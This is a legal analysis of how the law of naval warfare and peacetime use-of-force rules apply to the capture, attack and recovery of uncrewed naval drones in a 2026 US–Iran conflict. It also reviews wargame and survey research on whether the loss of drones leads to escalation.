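The law of naval warfare applies whenever two states are fighting, even if neither has declared war. *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues*, a guide to the Iran conflict from the American legal forum Just Security, explains that this law prevails over the peacetime law of the sea where the two conflict. Outside neutral waters, a navy may attack enemy warships and naval auxiliaries, including ships that collect intelligence, at any time and without warning. On 4 March an American submarine sank the Iranian frigate *Dena* about 19 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law* (Kraska, 2026) defends the attack. A separate Just Security article on the sinking points out that the submarine had no duty to demand surrender first.

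Whether a drone is a ship matters much less in wartime. Iran may attack or take a Dive-LD that surveys the Gulf for American forces, either as a naval auxiliary if it is a ship or as enemy military equipment if it is not. A drone's status still affects whether it may stop and capture other vessels.

A Saildrone that its maker owns and operates is harder to classify, because it might count as an enemy merchant vessel. The other side may capture such a vessel for its nationality alone, but may attack it only if it contributes to the fighting and cannot be captured. Just Security lists gathering tactical intelligence as one such contribution, so a company's Saildrone that reported the movements of Iranian boats to CENTCOM would lose its protection from attack.

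Taking a merchant ship does not make the captor its owner. A prize court, a national court that applies the law of capture, must first confirm the capture. The Oxford Manual of 1913, a code of naval war, calls this step confiscation. Prize courts also give private and neutral owners a chance to object. According to *Reevaluating Booty Bounty Blockade and Prize*, these courts originally drew up inventories of captured goods so that the government received its full share, and Britain last used a prize court under a royal order of 1939.

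Captured military craft need no such hearing. Under the US Navy's handbook, an enemy warship becomes the property of the captor's government at the moment of capture. A similar rule on land gives an army the tanks and rifles it takes from the enemy, so the captor also acquires a UUV that counts only as equipment. The captor owns the craft whether it broke down, ran aground or fell into a trap. Iran may therefore open a captured Dive-LD, copy it, show it on television or sell it to another country. It need not return the vehicle after the war unless the peace terms require it.

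Pauses in the fighting do not restore immunity. A ceasefire suspends attacks without ending the armed conflict, so a capture during one may break the ceasefire's terms but is still a wartime capture. The United States is badly placed to claim peacetime immunity for its drones during a ceasefire, because it has used wartime powers against Iranian shipping during one. At one stage, as Just Security noted in an article on ship seizures, Washington was observing a ceasefire while enforcing a naval blockade, which is an act of war with no legal basis in peacetime.

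### When a craft drifts into neutral waters

Belligerents may not attack or capture each other's vessels in neutral waters. Hague Convention XIII of 1907 requires a neutral state to use the means it has to prevent this, and to stop either side from using its ports as a base. The neutral government may not supply warships or war material to a belligerent. If a belligerent's warship stays in a neutral port longer than the rules allow, normally 24 hours, the neutral state may intern the ship and its crew, which means holding them for the rest of the war. Early in the present conflict, Sri Lanka interned the Iranian naval vessel *Bushehr* and India interned the *Lavan*.

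Drone boats from the war between Russia and Ukraine have reached other countries around the Black Sea. In late September 2025 Turkish fishermen found one off Trabzon and towed it into a harbour. Press reports identified it as a Ukrainian Magura. In December 2025 Romania's defence ministry announced that, about 36 nautical miles off Constanța, navy divers had blown up a drifting Sea Baby, another Ukrainian type, because it endangered shipping.

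Turkey's position was more delicate because the boat was in a Turkish harbour. If Turkey had let Russia collect it, it would have allowed a capture on neutral territory, but returning a working attack boat to Ukraine would arguably have supplied war material to a belligerent. The safest course for a neutral is to make such a boat harmless and then either destroy it or keep it until the war ends. The 24-hour rule is of little help, since a boat with no fuel and no radio link cannot leave when ordered to, and there is no crew to intern.

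Romania acted outside its territorial sea, in waters where Russia could lawfully have captured the boat. Neutrality did not require Romania to act there, but the danger to shipping was a good reason to do so. Few would expect a navy to return a drifting boat full of explosives to its owner. Romania also gives Ukraine weapons, so on a strict view it is not fully neutral. Its defenders answer that a state may help the victim of aggression without becoming a party to the war.

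Neutrality matters in the Gulf because Oman's territorial sea covers one side of the Strait of Hormuz. Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC says hit U.S. sea drone in Hormuz Strait* (2026) reports the IRGC's claim that, after Iranian strikes on the US naval base in Bahrain, American Saildrones now operate from Khasab, an Omani port on the strait. If the claim is true and Oman is neutral, Oman is failing in its duty to stop a warring state from using its ports as a base. Iran could then argue that it may act against the drones itself.

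Oman's neutrality is disputed. Its sultan says the country is neutral, but Iran has struck Omani territory. Just Security applies the general rule that hostilities between two states create an armed conflict between them, even if one or both deny it. If this makes Oman a belligerent, no part of the strait is neutral, and Iran and the United States may capture each other's craft anywhere in it. Otherwise, they may do so only on the Iranian side. Iran says it made its captures in the strait or at its entrance, which is too vague to show whose waters they were in.

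### Rescue boat and attack boat

Before Iran said that it had captured a Corsair, the United States had already used the type in the war, including to rescue two airmen. In June their Apache helicopter came down near the strait, and US military officials said that Iranian forces had fired on it. The airmen spent two hours in the water before a Corsair picked them up and carried them to where another helicopter could collect them. WorkBoat describes the pickup as a first for the American uncrewed fleet and dates the crash to 8 June, while The Maritime Executive gives 6 June.

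About five weeks later, in the July attack on Bandar Abbas, American forces used sea drones in combat for the first time, according to the CENTCOM announcement quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026). CENTCOM said the purpose was to weaken Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping. A ceasefire agreed in June was already breaking down.

The July attack removed any doubt for Iran that a Corsair could be dangerous. It changed little legally, because Iran could already lawfully attack or capture any Corsair operating for the American military.

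### The Dive-LD and the burning Saildrone

Fighting resumed in early September after a lull of about a month. On 5 September CENTCOM said it had struck three Iranian oil tankers in retaliation for ballistic missiles fired at two US Navy ships, according to NHPR's *U.S. and Iran trade attacks on ships as fighting flares up again* (2026). Three days later, Iran announced that it had captured the Dive-LD.

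The IRGC said its navy had "trapped" the vehicle at the entrance to the strait at dawn on 8 September. It called the vehicle one of the most modern US uncrewed submarines and said the US fleet had received it in 2025 (AFP, 2026).

A Pentagon spokesperson said that an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while "surveying regional waters in support of ongoing operations". The spokesperson called it an older model that collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. According to Ali and Brock (2026), in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, the statement did not address Iran's claim to have captured the drone. A CENTCOM spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, acknowledged only that the US military no longer had the vehicle, and Anduril confirmed the loss.

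The two accounts are mostly compatible. The vehicle could have failed on 7 September and drifted until an Iranian boat reached it the next morning. A vehicle delivered in 2025 could also be an older version of a product that its maker keeps changing. The accounts conflict mainly over the word "trapped", which implies that Iran caused the loss, and Iran has offered no public evidence of that. The cause doesn't matter legally, because the survey work the Pentagon described made the vehicle a military object that Iran could lawfully take.

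Even without secret equipment, the vehicle may be useful to its new owner. Iran specialist Farzin Nadimi expects the IRGC to use it to improve its own designs and Iran to exploit it for propaganda (Barrett, 2026, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*).

On 9 September Iran released a video that purported to show a Saildrone burning near the strait. The next day the IRGC said that its navy had struck the craft at the strait's entrance while it was on an "aggressive mission". It also said that the strait was closed and that it would target "any hostile presence" there. An American official replied that every Saildrone was "accounted for and fully operational". A navy should know how many drones it has, but outsiders cannot check the count. The video alone does not prove either account. If Iran did hit a Saildrone on military surveillance outside neutral waters, the attack was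 lawful.

### The September shooting

People may have died in the next incident. On Monday 14 September Iranian state media, citing a provincial official, reported an attack on two fishing boats in Hormozgan, the province on the Iranian side of the strait, and said several fishermen were missing. On Tuesday Hawkins said "Iranian small boats" had tried to take an American uncrewed surface vessel, which he identified as a Saildrone, and had failed "after CENTCOM forcefully responded". The US military said it had destroyed two boats. Toropin reports both accounts, which probably describe the same event.

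The accounts do not directly contradict each other. Hawkins, as quoted, did not say that the boats belonged to the IRGC, and the Iranian report, as Toropin summarises it, does not mention a drone. Fishing boats could have tried to take the Saildrone, with or without IRGC members aboard. Whether the Americans acted lawfully depends mainly on who was in the boats and what they were doing.

| Who was aboard | Could they lawfully capture the drone? | Could US forces lawfully attack them? |
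|---|---|---|
| Guards in a marked naval boat | Yes | Yes, without warning |
| Guards in a fishing boat | Doubtful, because the boat has no naval marks | Yes, once identified |
| Fishermen helping the IRGC | No | Yes, while they were doing so |
| Fishermen who wanted to keep or sell the drone | No | Probably not |
| Fishermen who happened to be nearby | They took nothing | No |

Iran had the right to capture the Saildrone, but on the usual view only its warships and military aircraft could do so. A marked IRGC boat under an officer's command counts as a warship, while a fishing crew that takes an enemy drone for its government is acting much like a privateer. If the Guards were in naval boats, US forces could have attacked them anywhere outside neutral waters, whether or not they had seized the Saildrone.

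Fishing boats have long had special protection in war. In 1898, during its war with Spain, the US Navy captured two small boats that were fishing off Cuba and sold them as prizes. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Paquete Habana* (1900) that international custom exempted coastal fishing boats from capture, and it ordered the government to pay the owners. The reason was partly humanitarian, since the crews were poor people who fed their communities and posed no threat to a navy.

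Hague Convention XI of 1907 put the exemption into a treaty. The exemption covers boats used only for coastal fishing and ends "as soon as they take any part whatever in hostilities". The same article prohibits governments from using such boats for military purposes while the boats keep their peaceful appearance. Iran would therefore have broken the law if it sent Guards out disguised as fishermen, and it would have put real fishermen in danger. Modern manuals exempt the boats from attack as well as capture, provided that they are "innocently employed".

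The boats may well have lost their special protection, because hauling in an enemy's drone is not fishing. The people aboard are separately protected as civilians, and they lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross committee's 2009 guidance, a person takes a direct part if the act harms one side's military, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help the other side. Capturing military equipment can meet all three conditions, but the guidance lists stealing it for private use as an example that fails the last one. Soldiers therefore may not treat a fisherman as a fighter if he took the drone to sell its solar panels.

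The guidance is influential but not binding, and the United States does not accept all of it. A commander watching through a drone's camera cannot see motives. The law judges the attack by what the commander could reasonably have known at the time, and requires the commander to take feasible steps to check the target. Identification is especially hard in these waters because Iran often hid its hundreds or thousands of fast boats among civilian vessels, according to maritime security specialists cited by The Jerusalem Post. This makes an honest mistake more likely, but it is also a reason to check more carefully, since American forces know that many of the small boats they see are civilian.

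In the Gulf in 2022, US forces recovered a Saildrone from the IRGC without shooting. If a similar response was possible in September, it would have been wiser against boats that might have been civilian, but it could have been more dangerous than in 2022 because Iran was now firing missiles at American ships. In his quoted statement, Hawkins did not say whether US forces warned the boats before firing.

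Whoever was aboard, the Second Geneva Convention required both sides to take all possible measures after the engagement to search for the shipwrecked. Toropin mentions no search. Without video, the names of the missing men or evidence of who sent them, nobody can say with confidence whether the shooting was lawful.

### The mine-laying drones

The American attacks on Iranian sea drones in late November and early December are legally much simpler, because nobody was aboard. CENTCOM said it destroyed an uncrewed vessel on 29 November, after watching the IRGC launch it, as the vessel tried to lay mines in the strait, according to Arab News' *US says it destroyed Iranian sea drone attempting to lay mines* (2026). On 3 December an American aircraft destroyed a second vessel, which CENTCOM said the IRGC had launched from Iran's central coastal region. CENTCOM published surveillance footage of the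 second vessel.

On 4 December Iran's IRGC Navy said that three oil tankers had struck mines since the previous night. It has repeatedly claimed that mines are hitting ships outside the routes it authorises. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*, notes that nobody had independently confirmed that week's claims, and that the destruction of a second drone does not prove that Iran had laid any new mines. CENTCOM had said on 30 November that the main routes were still clear.

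A state at war may lay mines in its own territorial waters, its enemy's, and international waters, but it must give warning when military conditions allow and may not use mines to block neutral ships from an international strait. Even if Iran's mining had been lawful, the drones would have been lawful targets, just as a crewed Iranian minelayer would be. CENTCOM only had to identify them correctly and avoid excessive harm to any civilians nearby. American forces could also have captured the drones, and the United States would then have owned them, but boarding a boat carrying live mines is dangerous.

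### The Corsair in December

On Friday 4 December an American F-16 fighter crashed near the strait, and a Corsair helped rescue the pilot. Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 crashes near Strait of Hormuz, pilot rescued by drone boat* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that this was the second rescue of the war involving a Corsair. President Trump said the pilot was in good shape but the cause of the crash was unclear, according to AP's *F-16 fighter jet goes down over the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran's position is also unclear. The Maritime Executive reports that Iran denied any part in the crash, but the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, summarising the IRGC's statement, refers to the aircraft as shot down.

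The next day, the IRGC announced that it had captured a Corsair, which it said was the same boat that had rescued the pilot. It said its forces had cut the boat's satellite and radio links to the American control centre before taking control. It also warned that it was watching any movement in the area and would not hesitate to defend Iran, according to Press TV's *IRGC Navy says trapped and captured US sea drone* (2026).

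Iran has better evidence that it has the boat than that it took over the controls. Fars, a news agency close to the IRGC, published a photograph, reproduced by The Maritime Executive, of a grey Corsair numbered 323 lying in shallow surf. The IRGC claims both to have cut the boat's radio link and to have steered it, which is much harder. Jamming can cut the link without breaking its encryption, but steering the boat through that link requires commands that the boat's control system will accept as genuine. The photograph fits a hack, but it fits equally well with a breakdown, a tow, or a jammed boat that lost its way and ran aground.

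RIA's report on the evening of 5 December included no American confirmation of the loss, whereas after the Dive-LD incident the Pentagon acknowledged a malfunction on the day of Iran's announcement. Iran has shown only a beached hull, so the cause can only be guessed at until it shows more or the United States comments.

The boat's part in the rescue does not make its capture unlawful. The law protects coastal lifeboats and similar small rescue craft, generally ones whose details their government has given to the enemy in advance. It does not protect a military boat that rescues a pilot between other missions. The captured Corsair also appears to carry a surveillance radar. If Iran had seized it with the injured pilot aboard, he would have become a prisoner of war with a right to medical care, but Iran could still have kept the boat.

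### What carries over to peacetime

None of these captures is evidence that a drone lacks immunity in peacetime. The United States could stay silent about immunity in September without giving up its old position, because a claim of immunity would have failed against an enemy. Iran kept the Dive-LD under the ordinary law of capture, which would also have entitled it to keep a crewed American patrol boat, even though nobody doubts that such a boat has immunity in peacetime. The September shooting also sets no precedent for firing on a thief in peacetime, because the United States relied on wartime rules about targets.

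The war may still affect later peacetime arguments. A coastal state that finds a Corsair in its territorial sea can now point out that American forces have used three of them to attack a naval base. That makes an inspection easier to defend politically, though it does not prove that a particular boat is armed or that its passage is unlawful. The owner would have a stronger answer if its attack and surveillance boats looked different.

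When the war ends, craft that Iran captured during the fighting will remain Iranian property, but any American drone still at sea will regain its peacetime protection. If a UUV breaks down during the war and drifts onto an Iranian beach after the fighting has stopped for good, the United States could reasonably demand it back, because Iran would not have captured it during the war. But the two governments might not agree on when the war ended, given ceasefires that collapse and a blockade that continued through one of them.

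## In peacetime, may a state use force to keep or recover its craft?

In peacetime, a state usually may not use force to keep or recover its craft unless the people taking it attack someone. Most seizures outside territorial waters wrong the owner, but that alone does not permit a violent response. Without the Security Council's authority, a state may use force against another state only in self-defence. American forces that fired on boats around a Saildrone in September 2026 could rely on the rules of war. In peacetime, they would have had to show that the seizure was a use of force, that it was grave enough to be an armed attack, and that shooting was necessary and proportionate.

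### Is taking a drone a use of force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes, but it does not define force. Boarding a crewed patrol boat at gunpoint would surely qualify. It is less clear whether lifting an unattended glider into a dinghy would, since this threatens nobody and may not damage the glider.

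The craft's owner can argue that the other state needed no weapons only because nobody was aboard to resist, and that a navy should not lose legal protection by keeping its sailors out of danger. But coastguards regularly detain foreign boats, and other governments generally treat this as law enforcement, lawful or not, rather than as force under the UN Charter. What the seizing state says can change how its actions are classified. Lott (2022), in *Guidelines for Grey Zone Naval Incidents*, discusses an order from Suriname's navy that gave a commercial ship and an oil rig 12 hours to leave disputed waters. An arbitral tribunal treated the order as a threat of force because it was vague about what would happen if they stayed.

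Article 3(d) of the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) lists, among acts of aggression, an attack by a state's armed forces on another state's "land, sea or air forces, or marine and air fleets". This wording does not require a crew or even a ship, so a naval glider could be part of a state's sea forces even if it is only equipment. But there must still be an "attack", and it is doubtful that towing a craft away is one. Under Article 2, the Security Council may also decide that an act was not grave enough to count as aggression. A navy therefore has a fair argument under the definition if its drone was sunk by gunfire, but a poor one if the drone was only towed away.

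### Is it an armed attack?

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice (1986) considered whether the United States could justify mining Nicaragua's ports and arming rebels there as the defence of El Salvador and other neighbours. It held that only the "most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks, and that an operation's "scale and effects" distinguish an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". The Court set no minimum number of ships or deaths, but the loss of a $150,000 glider for five days must rank near the bottom in both scale and effects.

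The Court dealt with a closer case in *Oil Platforms*. In 1987 and 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf. The United States said the first attack was a response to a missile strike that had injured six people on the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker. The second came after the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine, injuring ten sailors. The International Court of Justice (2003) did not rule out that mining "a single military vessel" could trigger the right of self-defence.

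A navy that considers its drones warships would get less support from quoting that sentence than it might expect. The frigate was badly damaged and had a crew aboard, yet the United States still lost the argument because it could not prove that Iran had laid the mine. Mines with Iranian serial numbers had turned up in the same area, but the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The sentence also does not cover a naval instrument that is not a vessel.

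A self-defence claim can also fail if the craft is privately owned and not registered in the state making the claim. One of the ships in the American complaint, the *Texaco Caribbean*, was American-owned but did not fly the American flag, and the Court held that an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. The same objection would apply to a Saildrone that its maker owns and has not registered as an American vessel, unless the government could show that the craft was part of its forces.

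The United States had also argued that the Iranian incidents together amounted to an armed attack. The Court disagreed, but its willingness to consider them together suggests that a long enough series might qualify. Iran's seizure of three Saildrones in four days in 2022, all of which it returned, would fall far short. The Court also looked for evidence that the mines and the missile had been aimed specifically at the United States. Such targeting is easy to show when a seized craft has American markings, unless the state that took it can plausibly say it did not know whose craft it was.

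### The gap, and the American objection

Under the Court's approach, some force is unlawful but too minor to justify self-defence. The Court said that the victim may take "proportionate counter-measures", but it did not decide whether these could be forcible. Lott doubts that they can, citing the tribunal in the Suriname case, which considered it well established that countermeasures may not involve force. In a separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*, Judge Bruno Simma argued that a state may answer hostile action against individual ships with limited defensive force, well short of full self-defence. His argument suits drones better than anything in the main judgment, but it remains a minority view.

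The United States holds that any illegal use of force permits self-defence, so in its view there is no gap. Pedrozo, writing for SPIL Mumbai, an Indian students' society for international law, explains the reasoning: if a state may defend itself only against grave attacks, its opponents can keep each provocation just below that threshold and never face a military response. For example, a navy could seize another state's drones one at a time for years.

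Valencia objects here, as he does on warship status, that the 2022 American handbook rejects the Court's threshold unilaterally. The rejection appears in a passage on cyber operations, but the threshold applies to force of every kind. Another objection is practical, that a lower threshold lets more governments decide for themselves that they may shoot, including governments that have misunderstood what happened or whose drone it was.

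The dispute remains unsettled. Graham (2024), in *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, describes the meanings of "armed attack" and "self-defense" as consistently debated, though most governments and scholars accept some version of the Court's gravity threshold. For drones, the disagreement matters less than one might expect, because the American view removes only the gravity requirement. The United States would still have to explain why towing a drone away is a use of force and why its own response was necessary and proportionate.

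The gap restricts allies more sharply. Under *Nicaragua*, another state may use force on the victim's behalf only after an armed attack, and only if the victim asks. If Iran towed away an American drone and this was not an armed attack, a nearby British frigate could watch and protest but could not lawfully use force to recover the drone.

### Is shooting necessary, and is it proportionate?

In *Oil Platforms* the Court called necessity "strict and objective" and refused to give the United States any "measure of discretion" in judging it. It noted that the United States had often complained to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that attacking them was not necessary. American forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity". A commander who opens fire before asking for the drone back would have the same difficulty showing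 that force was necessary.

Force might still prevent the loss while the drone is under tow. Once the drone is ashore in Bandar Abbas, the seizure is complete, and a raid to recover it would be an attack on Iranian territory. The raid would also look like a reprisal, and the UN's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which the Court quoted in *Nicaragua*, forbids reprisals that involve force.

A state that claims self-defence must report its action to the Security Council immediately. The Court has said that failing to report may be evidence that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. A state whose navy fired on a towing ship would therefore weaken its case by not reporting it.

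Lawyers judge proportionality either by comparing the response with the harm suffered or by considering how much force is needed to stop the attack. The Court roughly applied the first test when it condemned the American operation of April 1988, which destroyed two Iranian frigates and other targets after a mine had damaged one warship and killed nobody. Under the second test, shooting the helmsman could be proportionate if nothing else would stop the tow, so that test is not enough by itself when no life is in danger.

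Killing people to save an unarmed Saildrone would be disproportionate. The US Navy has described the technology as not sensitive, which weakens any argument for lethal force. Such force might be justified if the captor was about to turn a boat full of explosives against a nearby ship. It would then protect the ship's crew, and the drone's price would be irrelevant. A navy might also argue that a captured UUV held data that could expose its submarines, but the danger to life would be remote and hard to prove to anyone outside the navy.

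### Self-defence with nobody aboard

Navies usually let a commander defend a ship, and friendly forces nearby, without waiting for permission from the capital. Military lawyers call this unit self-defence but disagree about its legal basis. Some regard it as the state's Article 51 right, exercised by the commander. Others see it as a separate customary right, or as each sailor's right to protect his own life. A sailor's personal right cannot apply to a boat with no one aboard, but the other two might if the drone counts as a unit of the armed forces and seizing it counts as an attack.

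American policy applies the idea to property as well as people. The unclassified part of the US standing rules of engagement defines a "hostile act" to include force used to impede the recovery of vital government property. But such rules are a government's instructions to its own forces, so they cannot give those forces rights against Iran, and a Saildrone may not count as vital. Nadimi, writing for The Washington Institute after the 2022 incidents, warned that a navy that treats drones as warships might protect them more forcefully and put human lives at risk. He wanted clear rules of engagement for cases in which the other side refuses to return a drone it has seized.

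Sailors sent to recover a drone keep their own right of self-defence, so they may fire back if the towing ship's crew fire on them. Sending a crewed ship after a drone can therefore create a danger to life that did not exist before. A commander who steers close hoping to provoke a shot would struggle to show that the resulting fight was necessary.

Force against the drone itself is easier to justify because it has no crew. Lott cites the view that even a police operation may, in exceptional cases, sink an unmanned ship that poses an imminent threat. An owner may also prefer to destroy its own craft rather than lose it, which wrongs nobody if it can be done safely. Firing a deck gun at a drone a few metres behind a foreign ship would not be safe.

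If private fishermen haul in a drone for themselves, their state has not committed an armed attack, at least on the Court's view. The stricter rules of law enforcement then apply, and they allow force only as a last resort. A ship normally signals the other boat to stop, then fires warning shots. It fires at the boat only after a further warning and if nothing else works, and even then it must try not to endanger life. These steps limit how a navy may stop a boat it already has a right to stop, and on the high seas it seldom has a right to stop a foreign fishing boat.

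### What the owner may do instead

The owner state can demand the craft back by radio, lodge a protest and tell the press. Its ships may follow the ship that took the craft at a safe distance. It may also take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling a diplomat or cancelling a naval visit.

Countermeasures go further, because they are acts that would normally break an obligation to the other state but are lawful as a response to its earlier breach. For example, the owner could suspend a treaty benefit until it got the drone back. Under the articles on state responsibility drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, the owner must normally ask the other state to comply first, keep the measure in proportion to the injury, and stop once the other state has ended the breach and made amends.

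Taking one of the other side's drones in return is an obvious candidate for a countermeasure. Nadimi suggested that the United States should reserve the right to act against Iran's uncrewed craft if Iran kept interfering with American ones. But countermeasures cannot lawfully involve force, so Washington could not call Iran's tow a use of force and then describe an identical tow of an Iranian drone as a peaceful countermeasure. If it said that neither tow was force, it could not claim self-defence.

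A state that unlawfully takes a craft must return it and compensate for any damage that its return does not repair. The United States would have a simple claim for the cameras missing from two Saildrones in 2022 if it could prove who removed them. Compensation is also the remedy that depends least on the craft's legal status, because a state can owe it whether the craft is a ship or just equipment.

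### Could a seizure start an armed conflict?

Whether a state may use force in self-defence is a separate question from whether an armed conflict exists, and the existence of an armed conflict affects which rules govern the force used. Petrig explains in *Use of Force in Hybrid Naval Warfare Contexts* that the permissive rules of naval warfare apply only if there is an armed conflict and the incident is sufficiently connected with it. Otherwise, the stricter rules of law enforcement apply.

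The first edition of the *Newport Manual* (2023) set a fairly high threshold for an international armed conflict. According to the Lieber Institute article by Heintschel von Heinegg, it concluded from state practice that "mere isolated incidents at sea or in the air" might not start one, even if they cause damage or casualties. By contrast, the *San Remo Manual* appears to apply the law of naval warfare "from the moment armed force is used". The Red Cross committee also rejects any requirement of intensity or duration, as *The difficulties of conflict classification at sea* (2017) notes. But the committee allows for mistakes and for officers who exceed their authority, so even on its view, a captain who seized a drone without orders might not start a conflict.

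The *Newport Manual* has since moved closer to the low threshold. Under the 2025 edition, according to Kraska's summary for the Lieber Institute, even minimal armed force by one state against another creates an armed conflict. The manual treats it as unsettled whether the whole law of naval warfare, including the law of capture, then applies at once.

That reservation matters for drones. If taking a drone were armed force, and the whole law of naval warfare applied immediately, the taking would start a conflict in which the taker was entitled to capture the drone and own it, so an unlawful seizure would in effect make itself lawful. It makes more sense to say that an unopposed seizure is not armed force for this purpose, or at least that it does not bring the law of capture into effect. Some states have considered the capture of a single member of their armed forces enough to start an armed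 conflict, but a drone has no one aboard to capture.

### The 2022 tow, repeated in peacetime

Suppose the United States and Iran are at peace, and an IRGC ship again takes a Saildrone in tow in the central Gulf, outside any state's territorial sea. The Saildrone is clearly marked, unarmed and owned by the US government. An American patrol ship is nearby.

| American response | If minor force does not permit self-defence | If any unlawful force permits self-defence |
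|---|---|---|
| Radio call demanding release | Lawful | Lawful |
| Following the tow with a ship and a helicopter | Lawful, if done safely and without threats | Lawful, if done safely |
| Cutting the towline from a small boat, without shots | Disputed | Lawful if the tow was force and talking had failed |
| Gunfire at the towing ship | Unlawful, unless its crew attack first | Almost certainly unnecessary and disproportionate |

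The radio call has no drawback and strengthens every later argument, because it shows that the Americans tried peaceful means and that the Iranians knew whose craft it was. The US Navy followed the tow in 2022. A threat to fire at that stage would have been lawful only if firing would also have been lawful.

Cutting the towline is the hardest case. If lifting or towing a drone is not force, it is hard to see why cutting a rope would be, so the Americans have a reasonable argument even on the Court's approach. They would have to stay off the Iranian ship, which has its own immunity. Their argument becomes much weaker if Iranian sailors are standing at the stern with rifles, because the American crew would then be starting a confrontation they could expect to turn violent.

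Gunfire cannot be justified on the Court's approach because the tow is not an armed attack. On the American view, the justification fails at a later step of the analysis, because the real incident ended without a shot and gunfire would have been the first thing to endanger anyone's life.

Some of these answers depend on the Saildrone's legal status. If it were a warship, the Americans would have a stronger claim that someone had attacked their forces, though they still could not lawfully kill anyone to keep or recover it if a radio call might work. If it were only equipment, a court might treat the seizure as a taking of property to which the UN Charter's rules on force do not apply.

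If Iran regarded the Saildrone as a drifting hazard, the IRGC crew would believe they were clearing a shipping lane when an American ship opened fire. Under the *Definition of Aggression*, the state that first uses armed force in breach of the Charter is presumed to be the aggressor. The IRGC ship is unquestionably a state vessel with people aboard, so Iran would have a better claim to self-defence than the United States had when the tow began.

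## Does the loss of an uncrewed craft lead to escalation?

The known peacetime seizures of American craft, in 2016 and 2022, ended within days and without a shot fired. These cases are too few to show how the next one will end, so researchers have run experiments and studied the loss of aerial drones, which has a longer record.

Some expect governments to let the loss of an uncrewed craft pass because nobody has been killed or captured, while others expect this restraint to invite more attacks. CIMSEC's *U.S.-China Tensions and How the Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk* (2019), from an American forum on maritime security, warns that autonomous craft make tempting targets and increase the risk of miscalculation. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, armed drones may also lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the state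 that sends them. Economists call this moral hazard, as when an insured driver takes less care.

Both expectations can be right, because the first is about how a government responds to one loss and the second is about how many losses there will be.

### The wargames

The best-known test of the first expectation is *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

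In the scenario, the invented country Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage fell inside Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

All three teams whose aircraft had a crew that died recommended a military strike, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike regardless of the aircraft, the chance that they would be the same three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical inference and relies more on what the players said.

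All four drone teams responded to the loss. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts for future drones and threatened force if Katunia fired again. The third sent a diplomatic protest, put American forces on higher alert and flew another reconnaissance mission. The fourth staged a show of force near the disputed region. Some of these steps could make a second incident more dangerous than the first. A fighter escort, for example, puts a pilot next to the drone.

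The discussions also differed in tone. One drone team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator", and a player joked about sending Katunia the bill. In a game where the crew died, an Army officer said, "The gloves are off." But players in both versions talked mostly about deterring the next attack, and three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation.

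The games compare a loss that killed nobody with one that killed four people, so they cannot separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of having a crew. The distinction matters at sea because a navy can often seize a crewed boat without killing anyone. Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 American officers does separate the two effects. It varied whether the aircraft was a drone and, if it had a pilot, whether he was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a piloted aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Seizing a crewed boat would therefore probably provoke a stronger response than seizing an uncrewed one, even if the crew were unharmed.

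Katunia had no chance to respond to the teams' plans, and the scenario contained only one shooting. The players were Americans with military experience, whereas a president might care more about public opinion. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to bring harsher responses, particularly from states with few drones to spare. He reports that a separate wargame showed that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down drones, which supports the second expectation.

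### What surveys add

In *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes its 2016 survey experiment on a territorial dispute. Half the respondents read about drones, and the other half read about crewed aircraft.

Among 259 Americans recruited online for a survey, 72 per cent approved of shooting down another country's drone over the disputed territory, against 45 per cent for a crewed aircraft. If their own country lost a crewed aircraft, 64 per cent would shoot down the next enemy military plane, whether or not it had a crew, compared with only 23 per cent if their country lost a drone. A separate group of 656 people with more knowledge of military affairs, nearly half of whom had served, showed a similar pattern.

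Among 263 Indian respondents, however, neither gap was statistically significant, and support for escalating over a lost drone was substantially higher than in the American sample. CNAS suggests that Indians may be more used to cross-border clashes because of the dispute over Kashmir. If so, restraint over drones depends partly on a country's history with its rival, and American results may not predict well how Iran or China would react. Neither study gives separate results for Chinese or Iranian respondents.

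CNAS also found that people with military service were more likely than others to support escalation after the loss of a drone, but not after the loss of a crewed aircraft. They seem to give more weight than others to the hostile act and less to whether anyone died. This may matter at sea, where serving officers usually make the first decisions.

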